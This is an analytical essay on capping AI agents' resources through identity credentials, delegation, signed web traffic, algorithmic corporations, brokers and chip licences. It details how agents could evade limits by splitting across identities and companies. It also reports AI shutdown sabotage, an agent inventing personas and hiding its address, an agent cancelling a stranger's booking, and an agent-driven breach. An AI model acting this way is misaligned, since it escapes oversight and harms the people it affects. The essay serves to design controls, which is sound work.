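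The registry for .cn, China's national domain, made the first attempt. For much of 2007 and 2008, a .cn name cost one yuan (about 10 to 15 US cents) and required little documentation. In December 2009, the registry introduced paper applications that had to include a copy of the registrant's identification, according to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*. The lowest reported price also rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

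Spammers almost stopped registering .cn names within days of the changes to price and paperwork, though they kept using names they had already bought for about six weeks. They turned to Russia's .ru, and by mid-January 2010 they were registering as many names there as they had in China. The total volume of spam didn't fall. Liu and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that spammers care about cost, but because the price and the paperwork changed together, the study can't show which drove the spammers away.

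The second attempt began in September 2010, when eNom, a large registrar, agreed to work with LegitScript, a company that identifies illegal online pharmacies. Liu and colleagues had a list of 14,286 .com names that led to pharmacies advertised in spam. eNom had registered 1,223 of them and put 825 (67%) on hold. Another 151 moved to other registrars, 100 of them to a single registrar within three days.

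eNom's action was effective against its own customers but reached only 6% of the pharmacy names on the list. It was also slow. Most of the 825 suspensions happened on 22 December, about three months after the agreement. In earlier research on a network of hijacked computers, spammers had used each name for less than six days on average. A spammer who expects to discard a name within a week loses little if a registrar suspends it months later.

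Liu and colleagues concluded that raising the minimum price of domain names everywhere would slow spammers down, but raising it in one place would mostly send them elsewhere. They also thought quick suspensions could work if enough registrars took part. The research on spammers' banks described earlier found that banks were a much narrower bottleneck, because sellers could not replace a bank as easily as a domain name. Both registrar cases are more than 15 years old, and ICANN's rules on abuse are stricter now. But registrars still compete for customers, and a buyer who dislikes one registrar's checks can try another.

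An agent with regular customers would lose more from a domain suspension than a spammer with hundreds of disposable names. It might have spent months building a reputation under one name, and its customers would have to learn a new one. Liu and colleagues suspected that the pharmacy sellers moved only the names they had invested enough in to justify the trouble. Suspension could therefore be a useful penalty for a fraudulent agent with an established business. It would be a poor way to limit the number of copies an agent makes of itself, because any number of them can share one domain.

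Many agents don't need a domain. A freelance agent can find clients and deliver its work through a marketplace, and an agent that trades cryptocurrency may have no customers who need to find it. Others can use a page on a social network or a free web address under a hosting company's domain. In those cases, the marketplace, social network or host can close the agent's account, and no registrar deals with the agent.

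## Identity credentials for agents

A company that checks a customer when an account opens can't tell whether that customer or an agent is using the account a month later. Agent credentials are an attempt to close this gap. They are verifiable digital statements of which agent is acting, for whom and with what permissions. Most proposals provide only part of this information. The table sorts them by what they connect.

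| Credential | What it ties together | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | One running agent and a set of records about it | Whether the records are true |
| Delegation token | An agent and the person who authorised it | Whether the agent is doing what the person wanted |
| Signed web request | A request and the web address where its sender publishes a key | Who runs the agent, and for whom |
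| Personhood credential | An account and one distinct human | Who the human is, and whether an agent is using the account |
| A-corp certificate | An action and a registered company with known owners | Whether the same AI also runs other companies |

Most of these schemes use digital signatures, as AP2 mandates and cryptocurrency payments do. A valid signature shows that a person or program had the right secret key. How much more a service learns depends on who linked that key to a person or company, and how carefully.

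### Identifiers for a running agent

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed a separate identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The identifier would link to information that people need before dealing with the system or after it causes trouble, including its safety certifications and whom to contact to shut it down.

Suppose an agent asks a hotel to reserve 20 rooms. Its deployer has given it an identifier and signed a record that names the model, the deployer and an emergency contact. The hotel looks up the record, checks the signature and stores the identifier with the booking. If the agent starts making and cancelling hundreds of reservations an hour, the hotel can call the contact and refuse further requests under that identifier. The deployer can also withdraw the identifier, so other hotels will refuse it when they look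 it up.

A deployer who writes an agent's identity record can also make up its contents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats identifiers as one tool among several. The others include identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company that is legally answerable for it, and certification, in which an outside party vouches for claims about the agent.

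Identity binding matters for spending limits because an agent may copy itself. The household assistant that Arbel and colleagues imagine makes 17 copies of itself, so together they would need 18 identifiers. A service that set a spending limit for each identifier would give them 18 allowances. To set one shared limit, the service would have to know that all 18 had the same deployer.

### Permission from a verified person

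*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) links an agent's credentials to the person who authorizes it. The scheme builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another and give an app limited access to their data. It uses three signed tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and the third records what the user allows the agent to do.

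Suppose a driver wants an agent to renew her car insurance for no more than $600. She signs in with an identity provider that already has her on record, and it issues a user token. The agent has its own token. She then approves a delegation token that refers to both, sets the $600 limit and expires after a week. The insurer checks the signatures, confirms that the permission belongs to this agent and covers this purchase, and keeps the tokens with the policy. If she changes her mind, she can cancel the delegation, and OAuth already has a standard procedure for this. The expiry date would also cut off an abandoned agent within a week if renewing the delegation required a live check of the user.

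Delegation becomes harder to check when an agent passes part of its permission to another company's agent. Dock Labs, an identity company, has designed chains of authority for this case. According to Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue*, Dock Labs found designing them a more interesting engineering problem than attaching an identity to a model. The receiving company has to check where the permission came from, what it covers and whether anyone has revoked it. A mistake at any link in the chain could give the last agent more authority than the user intended.

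### Signed web traffic

Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by their network address or by a line of text that names the visitor's software. Anyone can copy the text, and cloud customers often share or exchange addresses. Web Bot Auth, a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), would replace both identifiers with a signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works.

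The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key at a fixed web address. When the agent requests a page, it adds a signature, a description of what the signature covers and the address of the key. The website needs no earlier agreement with the operator to fetch the key and check the signature, and it keeps a copy of the key for later visits. It can then log the address and limit or block requests that use it.

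Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. In its simplest form, a signature covers the name of the website but not the page or the content of the request. Anyone who intercepted it could reuse it for a different request to the same website until it expired. Operators can prevent much of this by signing more of the request, but the draft doesn't require them to.

Operators cannot revoke a key immediately. If a key is stolen, the operator removes it from the published list, but websites continue to accept it until they refresh their copies of the list. In the draft's example, a copy lasts for a day.

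Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature shows only that someone with a key published at a given address signed the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised what it is doing. An operator can also abandon one address for another, and the protocol isn't designed to prevent this. Two of the three permitted ways to publish a key work from a page on a shared website, so an operator can create a new identity without buying a domain name. The scheme is for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. A limit on each signing address would do little to restrict an agent that used several.

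### Proof of a person without a name

Personhood credentials, by contrast, let a person show that their account is not one of a thousand fakes. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which an issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person at most one credential. The person can use it on different websites without giving a name or letting the websites compare records.

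Suppose someone joins a discussion forum. Their phone sends the forum a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential, together with a pseudonym that works only there. The forum checks the proof and records the pseudonym. If the same person tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same pseudonym, so the forum can refuse. A dating site would see a different pseudonym and could not match it to the one used on the forum. The forum can ban a pseudonym, and the issuer can let a credential expire or replace one that its holder has lost.

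Like other checks that require a distinct human, such a credential would make it much harder to split activity between accounts at a single company, and a banned user could not simply return. But its privacy protection prevents companies from adding up what one person does at different companies, so someone who rented eight GPUs from each of ten companies would look like ten unrelated customers. Having several issuers would cause a similar problem at a single company, since a person with credentials from five issuers could open five accounts there.

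The credential also doesn't show that a human is present after the account opens. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues list delegation to AI agents as one of its uses, so that a service could know a distinct person was behind an agent without learning who it was. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, already issues a similar credential to people who let a device scan their irises. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting scans in the country.

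### "Know your agent" in practice and in advertising

Payment and identity companies often call these checks "know your agent", by analogy with know-your-customer rules, but the phrase has no settled meaning. Visa and Mastercard apply it to programmes that register agents and give them keys. PaymentsJournal's *Know Your Agent* (2026) advertised a webinar, held with the identity company Data Zoo, on whether it was the next framework for trust in the digital economy. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and large businesses, uses the phrase for two habits, checking whatever evidence an agent brings and limiting important actions in case it brings none. He states that it is neither a detector nor a single product.

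The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers and proposes to extend the verifiable version, the vLEI, to agents. A supplier that received an agent's order could follow a chain of signatures to a verified person in a verified organisation and see what that person had allowed the agent to do. This would suit dealings between established companies, but a company's identifier could remain valid even if its agent grew without limit.

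iProov, a biometrics company, has published what it calls an experimental specification for recording that a person was present and approved a particular action. It addresses a real weakness in delegation, which is that an agent with access to its user's messages could approve its own requests. But a specification isn't evidence that the method works or that anyone uses it.

The table separates these schemes by how far they had got by late 2026.

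| Scheme | In use | Still a proposal or experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Card networks' agent programmes | Visa and Mastercard run optional programmes | A requirement that every agent join one |
| Signed web traffic | ChatGPT Agent signs its requests | A final IETF standard |
| Delegation | OAuth sign-in and limited app access | A common token that names both the user and the agent |
| Company identifiers | Identifiers for organisations | GLEIF's plan to prove an agent's authority across the economy |
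| Proof of human approval | Fingerprint and face checks on phones | iProov's specification for agents |
| Personhood credentials | World's iris-based credential | Several trusted issuers that most websites accept |
| Identifiers for each running agent | Private labels inside companies' own systems | A shared scheme that outsiders can look up |

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests, so a website that admitted only signed agents would have turned away nearly every product in the survey. The index covers what companies had documented in 2025. More agents may sign their requests now, and some companies may disclose more than they document.

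Competing standards may slow adoption further. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) records a July 2026 meeting where participants worried that rival payment protocols might fragment and stall the market. A merchant has little reason to support five kinds of credential when few customers present any of them.

### The standards bodies

The IETF has made the most progress on a technical standard for web traffic. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025) describes an earlier design that Meunier, who works for Cloudflare, was developing by himself. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group adopted his newer draft, written with Major of Google, on 1 September 2026. Adoption makes the draft an official working document but not a standard, and the group can still change any part of it. The draft does not cover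 human identity, permission or trust between websites.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify and authorise them. The paper asked for comments on a possible project and imposed no requirements. It mainly covered agents that companies run in their own systems, which are easier to identify than unknown agents from outside because an administrator can require a credential.

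The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. The paper found existing standards adequate for simple uses within one organisation, but much less so when agents work across organisations or pass on their permissions.

The FIDO Alliance, which now looks after AP2, has broader aims. Its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wants every agent to have a verifiable identity, every transaction to have clear limits, and every action to be traceable to a real person who can withdraw permission at any time, according to Biometric Update. The last condition would rule out an agent with no operator. But no standards body can impose it on sellers that don't adopt the standard, and none of these organisations has proposed limiting an agent's total resources.

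### A company for agents to run

Arbel and colleagues would give agents a place in company law as well as a technical credential. They divide identifying AI into two problems. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a human who may be responsible for it. "Thick" identity establishes which AI systems count as one agent, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did the harm. They consider agent identifiers like those of Chan and colleagues a possible solution only to the thin problem.

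Their A-corp, or algorithmic corporation, is meant to solve both. Suppose someone registers one and declares that they own it. The state gives the company a number and stores its public key in a register. The owner gives the private key to an AI manager, which can spend the company's money, make contracts and settle lawsuits. The manager issues other agents tokens with narrower permissions, such as buying supplies for up to $100 or only reading documents.

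A supplier that receives an order looks up the company in the register, checks the signature and confirms that the token covers the purchase. The signed order also serves as the log, so an investigator could trace it from the token to the manager's key, the company and its owner. The manager can revoke any token, and a court can seize the company's assets. The company can't escape liability by arguing that an agent exceeded its instructions, because the law wouldn't treat the agent as a separate party that could be held responsible.

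This is a plausible answer to the thin problem, within limits that apply to other companies too. A hidden deployer could pay someone to be the registered owner. Under the limited liability that Arbel and colleagues favour, an honest owner would normally lose no more than the money in the company. Courts could reach the owner's other assets in some cases, such as fraud or a company with far too little capital.

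Arbel and colleagues explain the less familiar thick problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If people always blame Anna for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, no punishment will deter Betty. If the twins share a goal and don't mind which of them achieves it, punishing only one may deter neither. A law that penalises AI systems therefore has to group them by their goals, but nobody can read those goals from a model's weights.

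Arbel and colleagues claim that ownership can group AI systems into units with shared goals. The AI manager of an A-corp needs the company's money and computing power to pursue its goals, and anyone who holds the main key can spend them. The manager therefore has good reason to share the key only with systems that want the same things. If it shares the key with systems that don't, they will waste the company's assets and the company will run out of money. Over time, the surviving A-corps should each behave like a single agent, and regulators won't have to know how many models or copies each one contains.

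### Does ownership settle what counts as one agent?

The argument is strongest against putting rivals in the same company. If one manager wants to book a flight to Istanbul and another wants Copenhagen, each has a reason to limit what the other can spend. But the argument gives an agent no similar reason to keep everything it controls in one company. Two A-corps run by copies with the same goal would repeat the case of the cooperating twins, and the register would list two agents even though there was arguably only one.

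Limited liability gives an AI a financial reason to divide its money between many companies. Suppose an AI manages $100,000 and has a 10% chance each year of causing an accident that costs someone else $50,000. If one company holds all the money, the AI loses an average of $5,000 a year. If the AI divides the money equally between 20 companies, the victim can collect only the $5,000 held by the company responsible, and the average loss falls to $500 a year. Dividing the money saves $4,500 a year, or about $237 for each of the 19 extra companies. Wyoming charges $100 to form an ordinary limited liability company and at least $60 a year to keep it.

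Arbel and colleagues expect registration costs, capital requirements and the inconvenience of running many companies to discourage this. Wyoming's fees alone would not. A minimum capital of $50,000 would work much better in the example, but it would also exclude most people who want an agent for small jobs. Courts could hold a human owner liable for leaving each company with too little money. That would solve the thin problem, though, because the deterrent would again depend on a person.

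The claim also assumes that agents keep their resources in A-corps. Arbel and colleagues reply that sellers of computing power will prefer registered customers because courts will enforce their contracts. Enforcement matters to a seller who gives credit, but a company that rents GPUs by the hour and takes stablecoins in advance has little to sue over. An agent with its own wallet could be as good a customer for that company as a registered one.

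Even inside the system, bankruptcy may be a poor test of shared goals. An A-corp could fail because somebody tricked its manager into paying out its money, as happened with Freysa's prize fund, or because its market disappeared. A rich one could survive for years even if its managers disagreed. The owner can withdraw the company's money as dividends, which gives an AI manager less reason to save it. Ordinary companies have the same incentives to choose loyal managers and still suffer fraud and infighting.

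The evidence so far concerns only the simpler claim that models respond to incentives. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models change their choices when the legal penalties change. They also cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown procedure in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend a form of self-interest to their copies. If so, copies in different companies would have a reason to help each other, which strengthens the worry about splitting. Nobody has yet shown groups of agents sorting themselves by goal as the theory predicts.

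An A-corp would give a court something to seize and someone to question, but a regulator could not count agents by counting A-corps. Competition between A-corps would also favour those that accumulate the most. Arbel and colleagues mention that voters might choose licences that tie an A-corp's size to its record of good behaviour, but they don't develop the idea.

### Agents that present nothing

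A more basic difficulty with all these schemes is that agents have to take part. A deployer who runs an open-weight model chooses the surrounding software and can leave out the part that signs requests or presents a token. The agent then looks like any other unsigned visitor, and most human visitors are unsigned too. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is a machine or has something to hide.

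Commercial agents from known companies can pass as human without being especially cunning. Six of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* identify themselves as a browser like Chrome and connect from home or local network addresses. The maker of one agent, BrowserUse, advertises that it gets past systems for blocking bots. Loosemore points out that an agent working in its user's own browser may send a service the same cookies, account details and device signals as the user would, and so look like a customer who has logged in correctly.

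An agent may disguise its identity without anyone asking it to. The Australian Marketing Institute describes an August 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour by agents. In the most severe case, an agent tried to get a public software project to accept its code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online personas and hid its network address. This is a second-hand account of a single case, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent with an honest deployer will always identify itself honestly.

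Researchers are also trying to recognise agents by their "fingerprints", the technical traces that software leaves when it connects to a website and uses it. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) sent AI tools to specially built websites and collected their fingerprints. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines several kinds of trace to try to identify which agent made a visit. Such methods could recognise popular products that behave consistently. But someone who runs their own software can change many of those traces, and a fingerprint can't show whether a customer gave the agent permission.

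Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough. Someone hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no chance to ask for its credentials, and a deceptive agent can present false ones. Some buyers and sellers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, because the trade is illegal or because checking costs money.

Voluntary credentials can be useful if services reward them with better access, higher limits or faster approval, because honest deployers then have a reason to show them. This sorts agents by how willing their deployers are to answer for them. Services must still decide how to treat agents without credentials.

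### Refuse, restrict or limit everyone

One policy is to refuse software that doesn't identify itself, which is practical on interfaces that only programs use. A cloud company could require a signed delegation with every automated request to rent a GPU, and no human customer would notice. Arbel and colleagues want a broader legal duty. Agents would have to register through A-corps, and a business that failed to check that registration could share liability for harm the agent caused.

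That duty would apply only when a business was dealing with an agent. Arbel and colleagues promise no new checks for humans who act for themselves, so an agent could avoid the rule by claiming to be human. A business with an ordinary website would therefore have to detect agents first. Suppose 2% of a million daily visits come from agents, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of visits by humans. It would flag 19,000 visits by agents and 9,800 by humans, so about a third of the visitors turned away would be human.

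A milder policy is to let unidentified visitors do only things that can cause little harm, so that far fewer people have to prove who they are. Visitors might read pages and make small purchases without a credential, but need one to move large sums or open a financial account. Arbel and colleagues suggest a similar, lighter version of their mandate, limited to fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

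However, small permissions can add up across suppliers, just as spending limits do. An action that costs little and that few people would class as high-stakes, such as booking a gym class, can also do harm. Holistic AI (2026) describes how an Australian asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the list.

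Loosemore's recommendation would have dealt with that case whether or not the gym knew it was serving an agent. He recommends that services check an agent's signature and permission when it offers them, but also limit the action itself through spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything unusual or irreversible, a receipt, and a way to undo mistakes. The gym's system should have stopped any member from cancelling a stranger's place.

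This is the most dependable of the three policies because it doesn't rely on the agent's honesty or on the service's ability to recognise software. It also protects against human thieves and against an honest agent that somebody has hijacked. Its weakest part is the confirmation. If the service sends a code to an inbox the agent can read, the agent can approve its own request. A fingerprint check on the customer's phone is better, though someone hired to approve requests could pass it repeatedly.

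Loosemore was thinking mainly of agents that act for citizens and consumers, but an agent that pays for its own server from a wallet may have no customer to confirm anything. Limits on single actions also don't stop an agent from taking too many acceptable ones. He reports that objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% in one Dutch municipality after a company launched an AI service for filing them. People were using AI to file these objections, and each one could have been proper. An open-ended agent could similarly place thousands of permitted orders, each below the limit.

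Services could combine the policies by refusing unsigned requests on interfaces meant for programs and applying the same limits to everyone elsewhere. Neither step helps if an agent breaks in, because it doesn't need an identity credential to do so. In September 2026, Spain's data protection authority announced its first notification of a data breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent, which had found weaknesses, logged in and changed personal data.

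### Privacy, exclusion and power over issuing

A credential that makes an agent easier to trace can also make its user easier to trace. Meunier and Major advise operators not to tie a signing key to one person, because websites could then follow that person's agent from site to site. A key shared by all of a company's users avoids this, but it hides which user was responsible. Delegation tokens contain more information, so they reveal more about the user. An identity provider that confirms every use of a token could learn which doctors, lawyers and political groups someone's agent had contacted.

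Arbel and colleagues want the owner's identity to stay hidden from trading partners in ordinary dealings, as it does with a payment card, but they also want changes in ownership recorded publicly. If anyone can look up an A-corp's number and find its owner, a shop can learn who sent an agent to buy medicine or a political book. The register could show the owner only to courts and investigators, but victims and journalists would then find it harder to learn who was responsible.

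Requiring credentials also excludes people who can't get them. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have documents but no recent phone, or can't complete a face scan. A disabled person who relies on software to use websites could lose access if a service refused everything that looked automated. Small developers would suffer too if each agent needed approval from several card networks and identity companies.

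Whoever issues or recognises credentials gains power over who can take part. Web Bot Auth limits this power somewhat, because an operator can publish its own key and each website can decide whom to admit. But many websites leave that decision to an intermediary such as Cloudflare, which could shut an agent out of many sites at once by refusing it. A government that issued the only accepted personhood credential could shut a person out in the same way.

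Having several issuers would reduce the damage from one unfair refusal, but it would let some people collect more than one credential. A service could compensate by lowering the allowance for each credential, but honest users who have only one would then get less. Issuers could avoid duplicates by comparing their records, but they would then need to share the identifying information that personhood credentials exist to protect.

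## Joining the checks into a limit on total resources

A resource cap applies to everything one controller holds, but each supplier sees only its own part. A cloud company can count the GPUs it rents to an account, and a bank can see the balance of an account it holds. Both can enforce their own limits while the controller's total across suppliers grows far beyond them.

Suppose a regulator wants a review before anyone runs more than 20 H100s, and tells every rental company to limit each customer to 10. The controller in the table stays within each company's limit.

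| Where the GPUs are | Name on the account | H100s | What the supplier knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company A | The controller's company | 8 | This customer is below the limit |
| Cloud company B | The same company | 8 | This customer is below the limit |
| Cloud company C | A second company with the same owner | 8 | This customer is below the limit |
| GPU marketplace | A person hired to open the account | 6 | This customer is below the limit |
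| The controller's own premises | None | 4 | There is no supplier |

If companies A and B compared their records, they would find 16 of the 34. Somebody would have to know who owns the second company to add the eight at company C, and discover the arrangement with the hired person to add the marketplace's six. No rental record would reveal the last four.

With more suppliers and more names, the gap widens quickly:

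largest total = number of suppliers × accounts at each × limit per account

A controller with five accounts at each of ten suppliers, and a limit of 10 H100s per account, can rent 500 H100s. If the suppliers added up what each name rented across all of them and applied the cap of 20 to each name's total, a controller using five names could still rent 100. The controller's total falls to 20 only if the suppliers also recognise that the same controller is behind all five names.

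Limits inside the agent's own wallet have the same gap. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends putting spending caps, time limits and lists of approved recipients as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the agent's other software misbehaves. This is good advice for a deployer who wants to restrain an agent, but one who doesn't can avoid the limits by creating another wallet.

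### What an extra identity is worth

A controller who wants profit will keep adding identities as long as each one earns more than it costs. An identity here means whatever a supplier counts as one customer, such as an account, a wallet or a registered company. Suppose each identity may spend L dollars a month, the agent makes a profit margin m on what it spends, and an identity costs c to obtain and lasts T months before a supplier closes it. An extra identity then gains:

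T × m × L − c

An identity that costs $50, with a limit of $1,000 a month and a margin of 10%, earns $100 a month. If it lasts two months, the profit is $150. If it lasts two weeks, it earns about $50, which just covers its cost.

Dividing by the amount spent gives the profit on each dollar:

m − c ÷ (T × L)

The cost of replacing identities therefore works like a tax on spending. The tax is 2.5% when an identity lasts two months and rises to 10%, which takes the whole margin, when it lasts two weeks. The table starts from the two-month case and changes one figure at a time.

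| Change | Gain per identity | Profit per dollar spent | Honest customers who pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150 | 7.5 cents | None |
| Price doubles to $100 | $100 | 5 cents | Everyone who opens an account |
| Lifetime halves to one month | $50 | 5 cents | People whose accounts the supplier closes by mistake |
| Limit halves to $500 | $50 | 5 cents | Everyone who needs to spend more than $500 |

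The three changes hurt the controller equally per dollar spent, so a regulator can choose the one that burdens honest customers least. Their effects also multiply. With all three in place, the tax rises to 20% and each identity loses $50.

Regulators can raise the price of an account by requiring better identity checks, as Japan's rules on phone numbers appear to have done. They can lower the limit on each account by giving new customers small allowances. An account's lifetime is harder to shorten because suppliers have to find the extra accounts, but doing so may be the most useful of the three. It doesn't affect honest newcomers unless a supplier makes a mistake, and one discovered account can lead investigators to the rest.

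The checks have little influence over an agent's profit margin. The freelance agent in the earlier example made about 17% on its spending, so a $50 identity would pay for itself in nine days. Fraud with a 50% margin would recover the cost in three days. A controller who cares more about growth or damage than about profit might keep buying identities at a loss.

A refundable deposit would raise the price mainly for people who lose their accounts. Suppose a supplier held a $200 deposit for a year and kept the money if it closed the account for evading a limit. The two-month identity would go from a gain of $150 to a loss of $50. An honest customer would lose only the use of the money, worth about $10 at 5% interest. But a customer wrongly accused of evasion would lose the $200, so the scheme would need an independent appeal.

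### When one phone number supports several identities

The price of an identity is easy to overestimate. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check meant to charge for each identity often charges for something several identities can share, such as a phone number, a network address or a device.

In their simplest model, a shareable resource costs K and supports up to s identities, and each identity has a further cost a that it can't share. (The letters here differ from theirs.) The cost of g identities is then:

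K × (g ÷ s, rounded up) + g × a

Suppose that $40 of the $50 cost of an identity is for a phone number and $10 is for everything else. If one number can verify five accounts, five identities cost $90, or $18 each. An identity that lasts two weeks would then make a $32 profit instead of breaking even.

Maleki and colleagues used published prices for phone verification to calculate that estimates per account overstated the real cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They cite earlier research on Google, which found that 58% of abusive accounts used phone numbers that each supported five or more accounts. They also modelled an attack on Tor, a network of volunteer-run relays that hides where its users are. In 2023, Tor raised the number of relays it allows at one network address from two to eight. In the model, this change cut the cost of controlling a quarter of the directories for Tor's hidden services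 by 8% to 72%, depending on how much an address costs compared with a relay.

Limiting how many accounts a phone number can verify works better than raising the number's price, because the increase can fall mostly on customers with one account. If the number in the example rose from $40 to $80, a customer with one account would pay $40 more, while a controller with five accounts on one number would pay $8 more for each. With a limit of one account per number, the controller would again pay $50 per identity and the customer with one account would pay nothing extra. Maleki and colleagues prove more generally that a low enough limit on sharing removes the saving without changing the price for anyone with one identity.

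Identity documents need the same treatment. A worker hired by a controller for $150 to open a verified account can show the same genuine passport to ten suppliers, and each supplier will count one customer. If the worker accepted the same fee for all ten, each account would cost $15. A limit on accounts per passport would work only if the suppliers compared records.

### Limits that splitting doesn't weaken

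Some rules are hard to evade by splitting because they apply to a ratio rather than an amount. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) gives an example from financial exchanges, which sometimes have to forcibly reduce customers' positions. The paper shows that dividing a position between anonymous accounts doesn't help a trader avoid this if the exchange starts with the accounts that have the highest leverage, which is the ratio of a position's size to the customer's own money. A trader with a $100,000 position and $10,000 of their own money has a leverage of 10. However they divide the position and the money, at least one of the new accounts will have a leverage of 10 or more.

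Splitting spending across accounts does not reduce a charge proportional to that spending. A 1% charge on GPU rent would cost a controller $10,000 on $1 million of rent, whether one account paid it or a hundred did. The charge would slow an agent's growth by reducing its margin, but it would not limit the size of an agent that could afford it.

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, describe a limit on amounts that still holds after splitting. They focus on agents that pay strangers because of a reputation score, which can be very cheap to fake. They cite a study of three public registries of agents that flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as possible members of coordinated campaigns, and put the median cost of pushing a score past a trusted level at under six cents.

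AgentValve replaces the score with lines of credit between participants. Suppose two honest agents each extend a $10 line of credit to a dishonest seller. The seller can create 10,000 more identities and have them vouch for each other for any amount. All payments from honest agents must still pass through the two original lines, so honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk at any time. In simulations with up to 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit.

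This method protects buyers but doesn't limit what an honest seller can accumulate. When a buyer is satisfied, the system frees the credit for the next payment, so an open-ended agent that did good work could collect $20 again and again. To cap an agent's total resources, the system would have to keep counting them after the buyer was satisfied.

### One broker for everything the agent acquires

The runtime authorisation system proposed by Zhu and Wang does keep counting what an agent acquires. It puts a broker, a piece of software that the agent can't control, between the agent and its suppliers. When the agent proposes an acquisition, the broker reserves the money or other inputs, sends the order, and quarantines whatever comes back. The broker then checks the supplier's own records to find out what the new resource can do, and activates it only if the controller would stay within every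 limit.

A spending limit can't replace a limit on total resources. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent allowed only one worker enrols four under different aliases. The workers are free, so a budget of any size would allow all four. The broker traces the aliases to one controller, activates one worker and keeps the other three in quarantine.

Their refund example shows the difference between limiting what an agent spends and limiting what it holds. An agent buys a credential and gets its money back, but the credential still works. Under a spending budget alone, the agent could then buy another. The broker keeps counting the first credential until the supplier confirms that it has destroyed the credential or permanently blocked its use, so an agent with a limit of one can't get a second before then.

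In Zhu and Wang's system, new permissions don't reset the count either, because permissions that the same issuer gives to the same controller under the same policy share one total. Under AP2, by contrast, a deployer who signs ten mandates gives an agent ten budgets. Zhu and Wang prove that, under their assumptions, an agent gains nothing by dividing an order, changing its alias or spreading the resources among its copies.

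The researchers also wrote a separate checking program for the 60 test cases described earlier. It reached the same decision every time and rejected all 89 records they had tampered with. In another test, with real software containers on a local machine, none of 16 unsafe attempts started anything it shouldn't have. The median time for a complete sequence was about two milliseconds, not counting networks, storage or suppliers, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. But the tests involved no real payments, online accounts or cloud companies.

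The proof assumes that every acquisition passes through the broker, but a hostile deployer need not install it. Even a cooperative deployer would have to block the agent's other routes, since the tested versions don't cover an agent that uses an ordinary command line or connects to a network directly. The proof also assumes that the broker can trace each alias to its controller, and Zhu and Wang acknowledge that there is no protection against splitting without this.

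Suppliers could make the broker compulsory by delivering GPUs and credentials only to approved brokers. They would have to provide much better information than they do now. Zhu and Wang examined 32 extracts from public specifications and other sources, including AP2, and none contained everything a broker needs to make its decision. Unless brokers shared their totals, a controller could register with two of them and get two allowances.

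### A licence that the chip enforces

A limit built into the chip would also cover machines that the deployer owns, which rental companies never see. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a signed compute licence that names a model, a computing budget, a period and a policy. The chip or its built-in software checks the signature, counts the computing the agent uses and stops when the budget or the period runs out. This works without a network connection. Because the chip counts computing whenever the agent runs, the licence would also limit agents that never train a model and therefore escape thresholds based on training.

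In their scheme, the people whom an agent affects decide whether to renew its licence. Supporters and opponents each contribute a special currency, and the support on each side is:

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the contributions on that side. If five supporters contribute 4 each, their support is (5 × 2)² = 100. If one opponent contributes 36, the opposing total is 6² = 36. The opponent has contributed more than the supporters' combined 20, but the agent may run because its support is broader, provided that the margin and the total support are large enough. More net support releases more computing power, up to a safety ceiling that the contributors can't raise.

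Under this formula, a contributor can gain much more influence by using false identities. If the opponent divided the 36 equally among four identities, the support against the agent would be (4 × 3)² = 144, and the agent would lose. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system has verified that each contributor is a distinct human. They also leave open what to do about an agent that persuades the voters to give it more computing power.

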